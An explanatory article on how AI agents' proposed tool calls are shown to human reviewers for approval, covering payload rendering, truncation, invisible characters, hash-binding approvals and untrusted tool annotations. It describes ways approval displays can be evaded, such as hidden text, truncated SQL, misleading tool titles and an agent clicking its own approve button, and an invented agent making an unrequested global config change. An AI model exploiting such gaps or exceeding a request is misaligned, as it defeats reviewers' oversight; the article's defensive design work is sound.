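# How AI agents' proposed actions are shown to people for approval: readable tool-call arguments, file diffs, previews and explanations

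## What a reviewer is asked to approve

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by choosing actions, such as querying a database or editing a file, and reading the results. The model can only produce text, so to act, it writes a structured request that ordinary software carries out. Some requests run immediately, while others wait for a reviewer, a person who reads a message about the proposed action (the approval prompt) and allows or refuses the action.

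Rendering turns an agent's machine-readable request into something a reviewer can judge, and it takes four main forms. Formatted arguments present the contents of the request legibly. A diff shows a file edit as removed, added and unchanged lines. A dry-run preview shows what an action would change before the change becomes final. An inline explanation is model-written text about what the action does or why the agent proposes it.

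### Tool calls, payloads and schemas

A tool is a function that a developer has made available to a model. OpenAI's guide to function calling gives the examples of checking the weather, accessing account details and issuing refunds for lost orders. Each tool has a name, a prose description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments, with each one's type and whether it is required. A tool call is the model's request to run a particular tool with particular arguments. The payload is those arguments exactly as the tool will receive them, usually in JSON, a plain-text format that writes named values with braces and quotation marks.

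A schema constrains the shape of a payload much more than its meaning. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. *Tools* (2026), part of its specification, includes a sample tool, `execute_sql`, with two required arguments, a region and a query. SQL is the standard language for reading and changing databases, and the schema requires only that the query be a string of text, so it accepts a statement that deletes a table as readily as one that reads a single row. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls adhere reliably to their schema, but a call that fits its schema can still do the wrong thing.

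Someone can catch such a call because approval happens after the model proposes it and before it runs. Microsoft's *Language Model Tool API* explains that the model only generates the parameters, and other software makes the call.

### A constructed example

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to extend Ada's trial to 31 January 2027. The agent responds with two tool calls.

Call (a) goes to a tool that runs whatever SQL statement it receives against the company's database. In the format of OpenAI's interface, the raw call looks like this:

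```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "execute_sql",
  "arguments": "{\"query\": \"UPDATE subscriptions SET trial_end = '2027-01-31' WHERE email LIKE '%ada%'\"}"
}
```

The backslashes are there because the arguments are JSON inside a JSON string, so each inner double quotation mark needs one before it. The statement sets a new trial end date in the `subscriptions` table for every row whose email address matches `%ada%`. Each percent sign stands for any run of characters, or none, so the pattern matches Ada's address but also those of people called Adam or people whose employer has "canada" in its domain name. In this database it matches 37 rows, 36 of which belong to other customers, but the payload doesn't include that count.

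Call (b) raises `max_trial_days` from 30 to 60 in the settings file `config/trials.yaml`. The setting applies to everyone, but the user asked for a change to one account. A reviewer could still easily take the edit for a necessary step, because a longer trial has to fit under the limit.

Call (a) is meant to produce the right result but reaches too many people. Nobody requested call (b), although it does exactly what its text indicates.

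### From proposal to execution

Call (a) starts in the client application, or client, which is the program the user works in, such as a chat window, a terminal program or a code editor. The client sends the model the user's message and the definitions of the available tools, and the model returns the call. Nothing has happened to the database yet.

The client then checks the call against a policy that determines whether it runs at once, is blocked or needs a person's approval. Symfony's *Human-in-the-Loop Tool Confirmation*, a guide for a PHP framework, gives a simple example. Its sample code lets a call run without a prompt if the tool's name contains "read", "get", "list", "search", "find" or "show". The name `execute_sql` contains none of these, so the client prompts the user. A tool named `delete_mailing_list` would run without a prompt because its name contains "list".

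By late 2026, several coding tools let software decide most calls and leave the rest to people. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. That model doesn't review ordinary file edits inside the agent's working directory, so call (b) would probably take effect there before any person or model had reviewed it.

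When the policy requires a person's approval, the client pauses. Anthropic gives developers a function that receives the tool's name and input, and the agent stays halted, indefinitely if necessary, until the function returns an answer. LangChain's framework for building agents saves the agent's state at the pause so that the work can resume later. The documentation for MUI's *Chat*, a library of chat components, names each stage of a tool call: the input streams in and becomes complete, the call enters the state "approval-requested", the reviewer responds, and the call ends with either output or a denial.

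Rendering happens during the pause. Under the MCP specification, a person should always be able to deny a call, but developers can design the prompt as they choose. Symfony's sample prints the tool's name and the raw JSON arguments on one line, followed by a yes-or-no question. In the editor VS Code, the reviewer expands the prompt to see the inputs, according to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*. The Cloudscape Design System, a set of interface guidelines, likewise recommends a short title such as "Allow tool-name?" and an expandable section for details such as parameters, to keep the dialog compact. For call (a), that design could show the question "Allow execute_sql?" but hide everything wrong with the call, including the pattern `%ada%`, until the reviewer expands the details.

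The reviewer can often do more than allow or refuse a call. LangChain lets a person approve a call as it stands, edit its arguments before it runs, or reject it with feedback to the agent. For call (a), the reviewer could replace the pattern with Ada's full address and let the statement run. VS Code's generic and terminal prompts do not allow edits, so the reviewer has to reject the call, tell the agent what to change, and then review the new call it proposes. The standard Deny button in MUI's library sends no reason, so a developer who wants the model to receive one has to build a custom prompt.

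Many clients also offer to save a reviewer's answer for later calls. Anthropic's version saves a permission rule, and later calls that match the rule skip the prompt. How much the answer covers depends on what the rule matches. The version in Symfony's guide leaves the arguments out of the prompt and stores decisions by tool name alone, so a reviewer who answers "always" for `execute_sql` approves every later SQL statement.

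Once the reviewer allows the call, the client passes the payload to the tool, the tool runs, and its result goes back to the model. If the reviewer refuses, the model receives the refusal and may try something else. A model can propose several calls in one turn, and in LangChain's framework each paused call needs its own decision, so the user who made one request about Ada would have two prompts to answer.

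### Who can do the rendering

The agent, the client and the tool's server (the program that performs the action) can each produce what the reviewer reads, and each works from different information.

Because the agent has the conversation, it is the only one of the three that can connect the call to the user's request and give a reason for it. But unless it has already queried the table, it has no information about how many rows the pattern matches. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) relies on the agent in this way. Zhuang and colleagues object that terminal programs present consequential actions as "opaque events or binary prompts", and instead provide a browser page with separate views for emails, plans and code. The agent submits its proposal to the page and waits. For code, the reviewer sees the command, a natural-language explanation, a list of affected files and a diff. The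 agent learns how to submit proposals from written instructions, with no change to its own code. This makes the system easy to add, but the pause depends on the model following those instructions. Zhuang and colleagues demonstrate the system in three walkthroughs and ran no controlled user study, so their work shows that such views are practical to build, but not whether reviewers catch more problems with them.

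The client has the payload, which is the exact text that will go to the tool, and the tool's description and schema. It can show all of these faithfully, but it normally can't see the data behind the tool. Tool authors can help. In VS Code, an extension's author can supply code that composes the confirmation message from the call's input. Microsoft's example is a tool that counts open tabs. Its message asks whether to count them and includes the tab group's number if the call specifies one. This kind of message is a template summary, meaning that fixed code produces it from the payload without a model. If the author supplies nothing, VS Code shows a generic dialog. A client also has to be careful about showing text supplied by the tool, because the MCP specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, the optional properties that describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they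 come from a trusted server.

A database server has the data, so it could run the `WHERE` clause of call (a) as a search and report 37 matches before changing anything. But it doesn't have the conversation. An MCP call carries the tool's name, the arguments and some technical metadata, none of which would show that the user meant one customer. In the July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server can answer a call with a request for confirmation. The client then asks the user and resends the original call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, mentions a query that would delete data as one use for this. Servers can also provide interactive pages, which the client displays in a sealed-off frame, through MCP Apps, an extension in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate.

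A server can prompt the user only after it has received the payload, so any private data in the payload has already left the client. For this reason, the Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to show a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server. Microsoft's *Chat participants (deprecated)* similarly advises extension developers that a confirmation inside an MCP App does not replace the client's own approval prompt.

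### Three questions

A reviewer has to answer three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the next.

Call (a) will run the SQL statement exactly as written, including the pattern. Call (b) will replace one number in one file.

A reviewer can no longer rely on the text of the call alone to see what it will change. The effect of call (a) depends on the contents of the table. The same statement would be harmless in a database with a single matching address. The effect of call (b) depends on how the company's software uses the setting.

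The reviewer asks whether a call's effect matches their request. Neither call does what was requested, although both are clearly related to Ada's trial.

Each of the four forms bears mainly on one of these questions.

| Form | Question it mainly addresses | What it would show in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Formatted arguments | What exactly will run? | The SQL statement of call (a) without backslashes; the pattern is visible, the number of rows is not |
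| Diff | What will it change, in a file? | In call (b), the line with 30 removed and the line with 60 added; not which customers the limit covers |
| Dry-run preview | What will it change? | For call (a), 37 rows |
| Inline explanation | Is that what I asked for? | Perhaps "Extends Ada's trial to 31 January 2027", which fits the request and omits 36 customers |

A reviewer can also answer the first question from a diff when the action is a file edit, because the new text of the file is the whole action. The inline explanation is the least reliable basis for answering its question. It can give a purpose for the reviewer to compare with the request, but a model writes it, often the same one that wrote the payload. If that model has misread `%ada%` as meaning only Ada, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake.

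To answer the third question, the reviewer also has to know what the request was. Often the reviewer is the user who just typed it. But Anthropic's toolkit for developers can send notice of a waiting approval by Slack, email or push notification, and the person who responds may be a colleague who has never read the conversation. That colleague would have no reason to be alarmed by "37 rows" unless the approval prompt also showed that the user had asked about one customer.

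## Showing exactly what will run

Fidelity is how closely what a reviewer sees matches what will run. A completely faithful display can still be hard to read, as call (a) would be if the client printed it as one line of JSON with every backslash in place. The sentence "Set the trial end date to 31 January 2027 in the subscriptions table" is much easier to read, but it leaves out the `WHERE` clause, which determines whose trial changes.

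*Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), a standard for displaying program text, describes the basic danger as two different lines of code that look the same on screen. This suggests a test for approval prompts: two payloads that would make a tool do different things should never produce the same display. The sentence about the subscriptions table fails this test because it would read the same whether the statement changed one customer's trial, 37 trials or all of them. The unbroken JSON passes, though few people could follow it.

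The test also applies to the tool's identity. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers can both offer a tool called `search`. A prompt that reads only "Allow search?" could then refer to either tool. The specification recommends that clients tell them apart, for example with a prefix, and warns that the servers may also share a name.

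### What you see is what you sign

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in a 1998 article about legally binding digital signatures. A digital signature is a value computed from a document's bits with a key that only the signer holds. Anyone can use the signature to check that the bits have not changed. But the signer reads text on a screen, not the bits, so the principle requires that the document contain no hidden content and that nobody can change the meaning of a signed message, by accident or on purpose.

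In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the phrase "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong" because a signer sees only one possible representation of the bits. They are right, and the same is true of approval prompts, where even raw JSON reaches the reviewer through a font and a text box of limited size. But developers can still pursue the practical aim by specifying which characters the prompt draws, how much of a long value it shows and how it marks omissions.

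The principle also depends on the computer that displays the document, because software that controls the screen or the button can defeat it. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product leader Vivek Vuppala argues that if an agent can click its own approve button, the record of the approval means nothing. For higher-risk requests, he recommends something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check.

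### Missing, late and shortened arguments

In the summer of 2026, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asked users to approve MCP calls without showing the arguments. A staff member confirmed in the forum thread *Reading content of mcp tool calls* that a recent change to how the editor rendered tool calls had caused this, and that the interface offered no way to review the input before approving. Users in the main thread, *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*, described a prompt with the tool's name and the buttons Skip, Always Run and Run. The documentation still described an arrow that users could click to see the arguments, but the arrow was gone. One user reported that a nightly build dated 7 August fixed the problem, and said they had waited a month for it.

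Several of the complaints concerned `execute_sql`, the tool in call (a). In the affected versions, the approval prompt would have looked the same for a harmless query, call (a), or a statement that deleted the whole table. Another user reported that when Cursor's automatic reviewer blocked a call and passed it to a person, the prompt showed only the reviewer's summary. The summary described the creation of a document, but the user wanted to check the document's text.

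As a stopgap, staff advised users to make risky tools ask for approval every time and to have the agent write the exact SQL in the chat before calling the tool. The user can then read a query before approving it, but the model writes the chat message and the payload separately, so the user still has to trust that they match.

The Model Context Protocol specification has recommended showing a tool's inputs before calling the server since its first version, from November 2024. Both the first and current versions use the word "SHOULD", which in technical standards marks advice that a developer may depart from for good reason, whereas "MUST" marks a requirement. The current version also recommends confirmation for sensitive operations and a clear visual indicator when a tool runs. It does not specify whether the client has to show every argument in full or how it should prove that the displayed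 arguments are the ones it sends.

Arguments can also appear too late. In Cursor, they appeared only after the call had run, as a staff member explained in *Execute_sql not showing SQL code for review*, so reviewers could use them to investigate a mistake but not to prevent it. The command-line program jp had a related bug. It printed arguments before the prompt only under a setting for unattended formatting, so for tools that displayed their arguments as JSON or as a function call, the approval prompt could appear before the arguments did. Developers can catch both problems with an automated test that opens a prompt and checks that every argument is on the screen before the approve button works.

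Truncation can be harder to notice, because the reviewer sees something that looks complete. The SQL in call (a) is 74 characters long. If a prompt cut it off at 50 characters without notice, the reviewer would see this:

```sql
UPDATE subscriptions SET trial_end = '2027-01-31'
```

This statement is valid, but it would change every customer's trial. A careful reviewer would reject it for the wrong reason, and a careless one might assume the software had already selected Ada's account. With a notice such as "24 more characters", both would at least know they hadn't seen the whole statement.

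### Characters that do not display

A payload can be displayed in full and still contain invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the standard that assigns a number to every character, describes layout controls. These characters are invisible but affect line breaks, letter shapes and text direction. Hidden text has misled reviewers, and sometimes people hid it for that purpose.

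It can also happen by accident. Suppose the agent copies Ada's address from a web page and the address contains an invisible character. A corrected version of call (a) that searched for that exact address would look right but match no rows.

Leroy and Davis recommend that editors offer an option to make invisible characters visible. Designers of approval prompts have good reason to turn this option on by default, because a reviewer who sees nothing odd has no reason to look for a setting. The marks should be unobtrusive, since some languages need invisible characters for ordinary spelling. Each character should also keep its normal effect on the text around it. Leroy and Davis give the example of a string in Arabic and English that reads "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google". If the display replaces the string's direction controls with visible marks and drops their effect, the string reads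 as if Google were the subsidiary.

Even without invisible characters, JSON that mixes Arabic with other text can be displayed misleadingly. Because Arabic is written right to left, a plain display can reorder the pieces so that a value looks like a key. Laying out each name, value and punctuation mark as a separate unit, in a fixed order, prevents this.

JSON also allows a numeric code in place of a character, such as `\u200B` for a zero-width space. A raw view shows the code, but a view that decodes it hides the character unless the client marks it. Look-alike letters from different alphabets need a different defence, because they are already visible. A programmer who changes keyboard layout halfway through a word can mix them by accident, and Leroy and Davis recommend automated warnings for these cases.

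### Binding an approval to a payload

An approved tool call passes through software before it runs, and that software can change it. For example, GitHub's toolkit for building on its Copilot agent lets a developer's code run before each tool call and return modified arguments. This has legitimate uses, such as correcting a file path, but if the change comes after the reviewer's decision, the call that runs is different from the one the reviewer approved.

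A client can prevent this by binding the approval to the payload:

1. Fix a canonical form, which is a single agreed way of writing the call. JSON treats two objects as the same if they differ only in spacing or in the order of their keys, so the client needs one rule for each. It should leave the text inside strings alone, because a changed space or letter there can change what the tool does.
2. Compute a cryptographic hash of the canonical form. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one.
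3. Show the reviewer a display generated from that same canonical form. If the client builds the display from another copy, the hash can't guarantee that the reviewer saw what it covers.
4. Store the hash with the decision, the reviewer's identity and the time.
5. Compute the hash again immediately before the tool runs, after any code that can modify the arguments, and refuse the call if the hash differs.
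6. Give the approval an expiry time and accept it only once.

For call (a), the canonical form might look like this, with the keys in alphabetical order and an invented name for the server:

```json
{"arguments":{"query":"UPDATE subscriptions SET trial_end = '2027-01-31' WHERE email LIKE '%ada%'"},"server":"billing-db","tool":"execute_sql"}
```

If anything later replaced `%ada%` with `%`, which matches every address, the hash would change and the client would refuse the call.

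The hash should include the tool and the server, because otherwise an approval for one database could be used for another. It should exclude the message's ID, because the Model Context Protocol specification requires a new ID when a client resends a call with extra information the server requested. That information is sent in a separate field from the arguments, so the client must also hash the second message if its record is to cover everything sent.

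Biometric Update's article applies similar rules to an employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for view access to a dashboard. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, and it later compares that record with the submission. A different dashboard or access level needs a new confirmation. If the connection fails after the system has saved the request, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request, so the single-use rule doesn't prevent ordinary error recovery. Vuppala describes a design and gives no measurements of how well it works.

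Binding fixes the text of a call, but the call's effect can still change. The subscriptions table may gain rows, or someone may edit a file after the client has displayed its diff. Some tools take handles, which identify something stored on the server. The MCP specification's example is a shopping basket called `bsk_a1b2c3`. A purchase call with that handle would have the same hash before and after somebody added an item to the basket.

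### When the reviewer edits the arguments

When a reviewer edits a tool call's arguments, the client has to treat the result as a new payload. TanStack's *Tool Approval*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building AI applications, specifies that the reviewer's version replaces all of the original arguments instead of merging with them. If the reviewer changes only the amount of a transfer, the client must still send both the amount and the recipient.

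When a reviewer's edit replaces the full set of arguments, the client has a complete object to display and hash, which makes it easier to bind the approval to those arguments. But if the editing form omits an optional argument and the client builds the replacement from the form alone, the edit deletes that argument without the reviewer knowing.

TanStack checks the edited arguments against the tool's schema just before the tool runs, as it does the model's original arguments. If they don't match, the tool doesn't run and the model receives the error, but the approval is still used up. The browser can catch the problem earlier if it has the schema. Neither check would catch a reviewer's typo of 200 for 20, since both are positive numbers, and the schema for call (a) would accept any SQL. A second look at the final payload is worth the extra click when the reviewer has edited something like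 a database statement.

TanStack also lets a reviewer attach a note to an approval, such as "Capped to policy". The note goes to the application's records, not to the tool, so a limit written there doesn't apply unless the reviewer also edits the arguments.

### When the model writes the call again

All of this assumes that the client keeps the payload while it waits for approval. But an agent can also ask for permission in ordinary prose and write the tool call after the user agrees. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this case in 48 short scenarios with 15 simulated tools. Models could ask the user a question instead of acting, and each time one did, it received the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action."

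The main results cover 227 such replies to eight models. The models then made 182 tool calls, always to the tool the benchmark expected. Pochampally could compare the arguments of 122 calls with the benchmark's intended action, and 56 (46%) matched exactly. When differences such as spacing and date format were ignored, 100 matched. Two people from Pochampally's lab, who didn't know which model had made each call or whether it had matched, examined 40 of the calls made after approval and judged them all equivalent to the intended action.

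The experiment behind these figures never showed the models the intended action, so it measured only how often they arrived at it independently. An agent copying SQL that it had just quoted to the user might do better.

Most of the mismatches were harmless. Across this experiment and the earlier stage, in which models acted without any approval, the exact comparison rejected 477 of 1,133 calls. An automatic classification attributed 357 of the rejections to representation alone, 59 to changed values, 38 to narrower or safer actions, 17 to changed targets and 6 to omitted arguments. These categories are rough, since the two reviewers judged all three changed-target calls in their sample to be equivalent. They also judged that all six narrower or safer calls in the sample differed from the intended action, so a call that may do no damage can still differ from the one somebody approved.

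A smaller experiment gave models the text of a message and approval to send or use it. GPT-5.6, Gemini and Qwen models carried out exactly the approved action every time, while Claude models did so in 67% of episodes and GPT-OSS models in 40%. When models failed, they asked for permission again, and none invented message text. Each family had at most 15 episodes, so the differences between families are uncertain.

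A client that bound approvals by hash but let the model rewrite the call would probably refuse many calls over formatting. A more lenient comparison would let more of them through, but somebody would have to decide for each tool which differences are safe to ignore. It's simpler to store the payload and run that. Storing it also means that the reviewer is asked about a definite action. In Pochampally's experiment, 107 of the 227 questions offered alternatives, asked about timing or mixed permission with a request for information. If a reviewer answers "yes" to "Should I extend Ada's trial now or at the end of the month?", it's unclear which action they have approved.

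### Keeping the raw view one step away

A common proposal is to keep the full, unreworded payload one click or keystroke away from every approval prompt. In jp, typing `p` at the prompt prints a call's raw JSON arguments before the user decides, according to a change note on Coveralls (2025), a site that tracks software testing. A user in *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls* asked Cursor for a similar toggle, and a staff member called it exactly the right direction.

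Some reviewers do use the raw view. In the Cursor threads, several people noticed that they could no longer inspect their SQL, and some called the editor unusable without that ability. But people who report bugs on a forum are unlikely to be typical users, and the threads don't show how many others approved calls without noticing that anything was missing. It's quite possible that most reviewers rarely open a raw view.

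A raw view of the tool call is worth keeping even if too few people open it for it to be relied on as a safeguard. It is easy to provide, and a single person who opens it can discover that the summary has been leaving out an argument for everyone. The raw view must be faithful, with invisible characters marked and nothing cut off, or it will falsely reassure the people who check it.

The objection is stronger against designs that put essential information only in the raw view. If reviewers have to click to find `%ada%`, many will approve call (a) without seeing it. The default view should therefore show everything that determines what the call does, and the raw view should let reviewers check that nothing was left out. A 74-character SQL statement fits in the prompt, so it doesn't need a toggle.

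## Making structured arguments readable

A client that shows the whole payload still has to decide how to lay it out. JSON can be hard to read because it contains backslashes, shows line breaks as `\n`, and can list arguments in any order, so the most important one may come last.

### A rendering procedure

A client can turn a payload into a readable card in nine steps:

1. Parse the payload and check it against the tool's schema. If either step fails, show the raw text with a warning, because a tidier display would rest on guesses. Reject a payload in which the same key appears twice. Parsers differ on which value they keep, so the reviewer could see one value while the tool used the other.
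2. Choose a renderer by server, tool name and schema version. A renderer for one server's `search` tool could mislabel the arguments of another's, and a server can change what a tool accepts after someone has written a renderer for it.
3. Put the action and its target first, since a hurried reviewer may read nothing else.
4. Decode escaped text. Unpack JSON inside a string only if the tool will do the same, because text that merely looks like JSON may be the literal content of a message.
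5. Colour SQL, shell commands and Markdown by the rules of their own language, so that a reviewer can tell a keyword from a value at a glance.
6. Print a name beside each identifier, as in "Ada Okafor (cus_0412)". The tool acts on the identifier, and the lookup that supplies the name can be wrong.
7. Give dates a time zone and amounts a unit. The number 5000 could mean €5,000, or €50 in cents.
8. Fold long values and harmless defaults, with an exact count of what the card hides.
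9. If no renderer fits, show the full payload as indented JSON.

Fixed code can do all of this. A model could write a smoother description, but then the reviewer would be relying on one model output to check another.

### The example as a card

The arguments of call (a) reach the client as a string:

```json
"{\"query\": \"UPDATE subscriptions SET trial_end = '2027-01-31' WHERE email LIKE '%ada%'\"}"
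```

Parsing the string removes the backslashes. The client can do this for any tool, and the result is indented JSON:

```json
{
  "query": "UPDATE subscriptions SET trial_end = '2027-01-31' WHERE email LIKE '%ada%'"
}
```

A renderer written for SQL tools can go further:

```text
Run SQL that changes data              billing-db / execute_sql

Set trial_end to 2027-01-31 in subscriptions
for every row where email contains "ada"

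    UPDATE subscriptions
    SET trial_end = '2027-01-31'
    WHERE email LIKE '%ada%'

1 argument, shown in full                    View exact payload
```

The sentence above the SQL is a template summary. The client's code puts the parts of the statement into a fixed pattern: set this column to this value, in this table, for every row where this condition holds. If the statement had no `WHERE` clause, the sentence would end "for every row". The code has to check a `LIKE` pattern before describing it with "contains". The word is correct for `%ada%`, but `%a_a%` needs different wording because an underscore stands for any single character. When the code has no wording for a condition, it should print the condition as SQL.

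Even adding line breaks to SQL takes some care. Two hyphens start a comment that runs to the end of the line, so this one-line statement changes every customer's trial:

```sql
UPDATE subscriptions SET trial_end = '2027-01-31' -- WHERE email = 'ada@example.com'
```

If a `WHERE` clause is commented out with `--`, a crude formatter that starts a new line before each `WHERE` would leave the hyphens on the line above, and the condition would look as if it applied. The client needs a real SQL parser to avoid this.

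With the card, a reviewer doesn't have to find the pattern among braces and backslashes or remember what percent signs do. "Every row where email contains 'ada'" is an odd way to pick out one customer, so the reviewer has a reason to ask how many rows match. The card can't show that number, 37, because the payload doesn't contain it.

The date is also incomplete, because the payload has no time or time zone. If `trial_end` stores a time as well as a day, many databases will treat `'2027-01-31'` as midnight at the start of that day, and Ada will lose the last day of her trial. The renderer shouldn't add a time or time zone that isn't in the payload, but it could add "no time given".

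### Three prompts from real software

A bug report to GitLab about its coding assistant describes an approval box that printed a proposed command as raw JSON, with the arguments first and the program last. In GitLab's *Fix bare JSON visualization of proposed command runs in Duo Agentic Chat*, the reporter complains of having to reverse the command mentally to understand it. With an invented command, the box would have looked something like this:

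```json
{"args": ["-r", "old reports"], "program": "rm"}
```

A client can easily put the program first, but if it joins the pieces with spaces, it displays `rm -r old reports`. That command would delete two items called `old` and `reports`, whereas the payload deletes a single folder called `old reports`. The client has to add quotation marks, as in `rm -r 'old reports'`, or two different payloads will produce the same display.

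The reporter also sensibly asks for syntax highlighting, a short summary and an expandable view of the raw command. Another suggestion is to hide the raw command entirely for a fixed list of common calls, such as creating files or issues. This goes too far, because a new file might be a script that runs at every login, and a reviewer couldn't tell that from the words "Create file".

Long text causes a different problem. The same report describes how issue descriptions in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and lists, flooded the chat with escaped text. In *MCP server tool visualisers*, a Cursor user makes a similar complaint about commits and updates to the issue tracker Jira, and asks for a way to choose which arguments the approval panel renders as Markdown, with the raw JSON still available.

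Server developers could already supply most of this information. MCP tools describe their arguments in JSON Schema, whose `contentMediaType` keyword can mark a string as Markdown or SQL. A client that read this keyword could pick the right display without any setting. But rendered Markdown normally hides link addresses and HTML comments, so two Jira updates that link to different websites can look identical. An approval prompt should therefore print each link's address beside its text and make comments visible. It should not load remote images, because that would contact an outside server before the reviewer decides.

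Seval, a command-line agent for security research, has a formatter for approval prompts that is about fifty lines long. It has separate formats for five tools, two of which are search tools.

| Tool | What the reviewer sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| `shell` | The whole command | Nothing in the command |
| `write` | The file's path and the number of lines | The text of the file |
| `edit` | The path and the first 80 bytes of the old and new text | Everything after that |
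| Any tool without its own format | The tool's name and the first 100 bytes of the JSON | Everything after that |

The format for `shell` is good because it shows the full command after a dollar sign, as a terminal would. If the arguments aren't valid JSON, though, the formatter replaces them with an empty value and prints `$ ?`, so a reviewer could be asked to approve a call without seeing its arguments. One of the program's tests has `$ ?` as the expected output in this case.

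seval has no format for `execute_sql`, so call (a) would get the last row of the table. Its arguments take up 87 bytes and would fit. But the sample `execute_sql` tool in the Model Context Protocol specification also requires a region. If the model put the region first, the reviewer would see this:

```text
execute_sql: {"region": "us-west1", "query": "UPDATE subscriptions SET trial_end = '2027-01-31' WHERE email LIKE ...
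```

The cut falls immediately before the pattern. The nine missing characters would take up six more spaces than the three dots that replace them.

The limits also allow fewer characters in some languages than in others. A comment in the code gives the limits in characters, but the code counts bytes. Eighty bytes hold 80 English letters, 40 Arabic letters or 26 common Chinese characters.

### Who supplies the format

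seval's developers wrote its formats themselves, which works well for tools that come with the client. They know what each argument does, and they can change the tool and its display together. They can't do this for a server that a user connects later, which is why the fallback matters so much.

MCP gives a server's developers a few ways to describe their tools. A tool can have a title for display, such as "Weather Information Provider" for `get_weather`. It can also have annotations, including four yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. According to a March post by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a client should assume that a tool without annotations can make destructive changes, may not be safe to call repeatedly, and reaches outside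 systems.

Clients can't assume these hints are true, because a hostile server can label a tool as read-only and delete files with it. When the hints were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the title. The maintainers worry less about titles because they think the worst outcome is a bad display name.

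For approval prompts, Hosmer's argument is stronger. If a server gives `delete_records` the title "View records", a reviewer who reads "Allow View records?" will probably approve it. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, from its C# toolkit documentation, warns that even titles may not describe a tool faithfully. Showing the tool's real name beside the title helps, but the server also chose that name. The safest label to show is the name the user gave the server when connecting it.

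A hint can still be useful when it calls for more caution. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, always requires approval for a tool whose annotations describe it as destructive, even if they also describe it as read-only. An unnecessary prompt does less harm than losing files to a tool wrongly labeled as safe.

Annotations can reveal little about call (a) because they describe the tool, so `execute_sql` has the same hints whether the statement reads one row or deletes a table. According to the March post, no MCP client then showed annotations as context in its approval prompts. A working group on annotations plans to consider whether some should be evaluated at runtime instead of declared in advance, which could allow different hints for each call.

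Developers who build an agent with a framework can write the description themselves. LangChain's approval component accepts a fixed string or a function for each tool, and the default description begins "Tool execution requires approval". One example in LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware* uses a fixed string to warn that deleting records is destructive and needs a manager's approval. The warning is the same however many records would be deleted, so the client also has to display the arguments, which LangChain sends separately.

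A function can do better. LangChain's sample prints the tool's name and indented JSON, which is a reasonable fallback. The function also receives the agent's state, including the conversation, so a developer could print the user's own words above the call. For call (a), a colleague who had never seen the chat would then read "extend Ada's trial" above "every row where email contains 'ada'".

A tool can also format its own arguments. The program jp lets users display arguments as JSON, as a function call, through a custom command, or not at all. *feat(cli, config): Add customizable tool parameter display styles* (Mertz, 2025) explains that jp can run a tool with a flag that makes it return a readable version of its arguments instead of doing its main job. The file-editing tool uses this to return a coloured diff.

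Having a tool describe its own action means running the tool's code before the user has approved anything. If the tool mishandles the flag that requests a description, it could perform the action instead. *feat(config, cli): Add `FormatMode` for pre-approval tool rendering* (Mertz, 2026) runs the formatter only after approval by default for tools that need approval, and lets users choose to run it earlier. Mertz calls this the safe default. It protects against a faulty formatter, but reviewers have to decide from the raw arguments and see the readable version only afterwards. A format that contains no executable code would let them see readable arguments before approval without this risk.

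### Describing each field: ERC-7730

Cryptocurrency wallets have such a format. A wallet asks its owner to sign transactions, many of which call a function in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain. The call is a string of bytes. Once signed, a payment usually can't be reversed. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a JSON file, called a descriptor, that tells a wallet how to display each field of a call.

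The main part of a descriptor for an invented function that pays an invoice could look like this:

```json
"payInvoice(address token,address payee,uint256 amount,uint256 due)": {
  "intent": "Pay invoice",
  "interpolatedIntent": "Pay {amount} to {payee} by {due}",
  "fields": [
    {"path": "amount", "label": "Amount", "format": "tokenAmount",
     "params": {"tokenPath": "token"}},
    {"path": "payee", "label": "Payee", "format": "addressName"},
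    {"path": "due", "label": "Due", "format": "date",
     "params": {"encoding": "timestamp"}}
  ]
}
```

The first line gives the function's name and its argument types. The wallet computes a short code from these and compares it with the start of the transaction data. It also checks that the transaction goes to a contract address listed elsewhere in the descriptor. If both match, it formats each field and fills in the sentence, for example "Pay 100 USDT to ada.eth by 2027-01-31T00:00:00Z". If no function matches, the specification recommends showing a warning such as "Unknown function" with the raw arguments, and it forbids the wallet from using another function's format.

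The blockchain stores the amount in this example as 100000000, because USDT uses six decimal places. An allowance to spend someone's tokens can be a number up to 78 digits long, which a descriptor can replace with "Unlimited". These conversions depend on correct information about the token, and even the specification contains an error. One of its examples gives the currency DAI six decimal places instead of 18, so it displays 1000000 as 1 DAI when the true amount is a trillionth of a DAI. Another example converts the timestamp 1709191632 to 08:27:12 with no time zone, although the time in UTC was 07:27:12.

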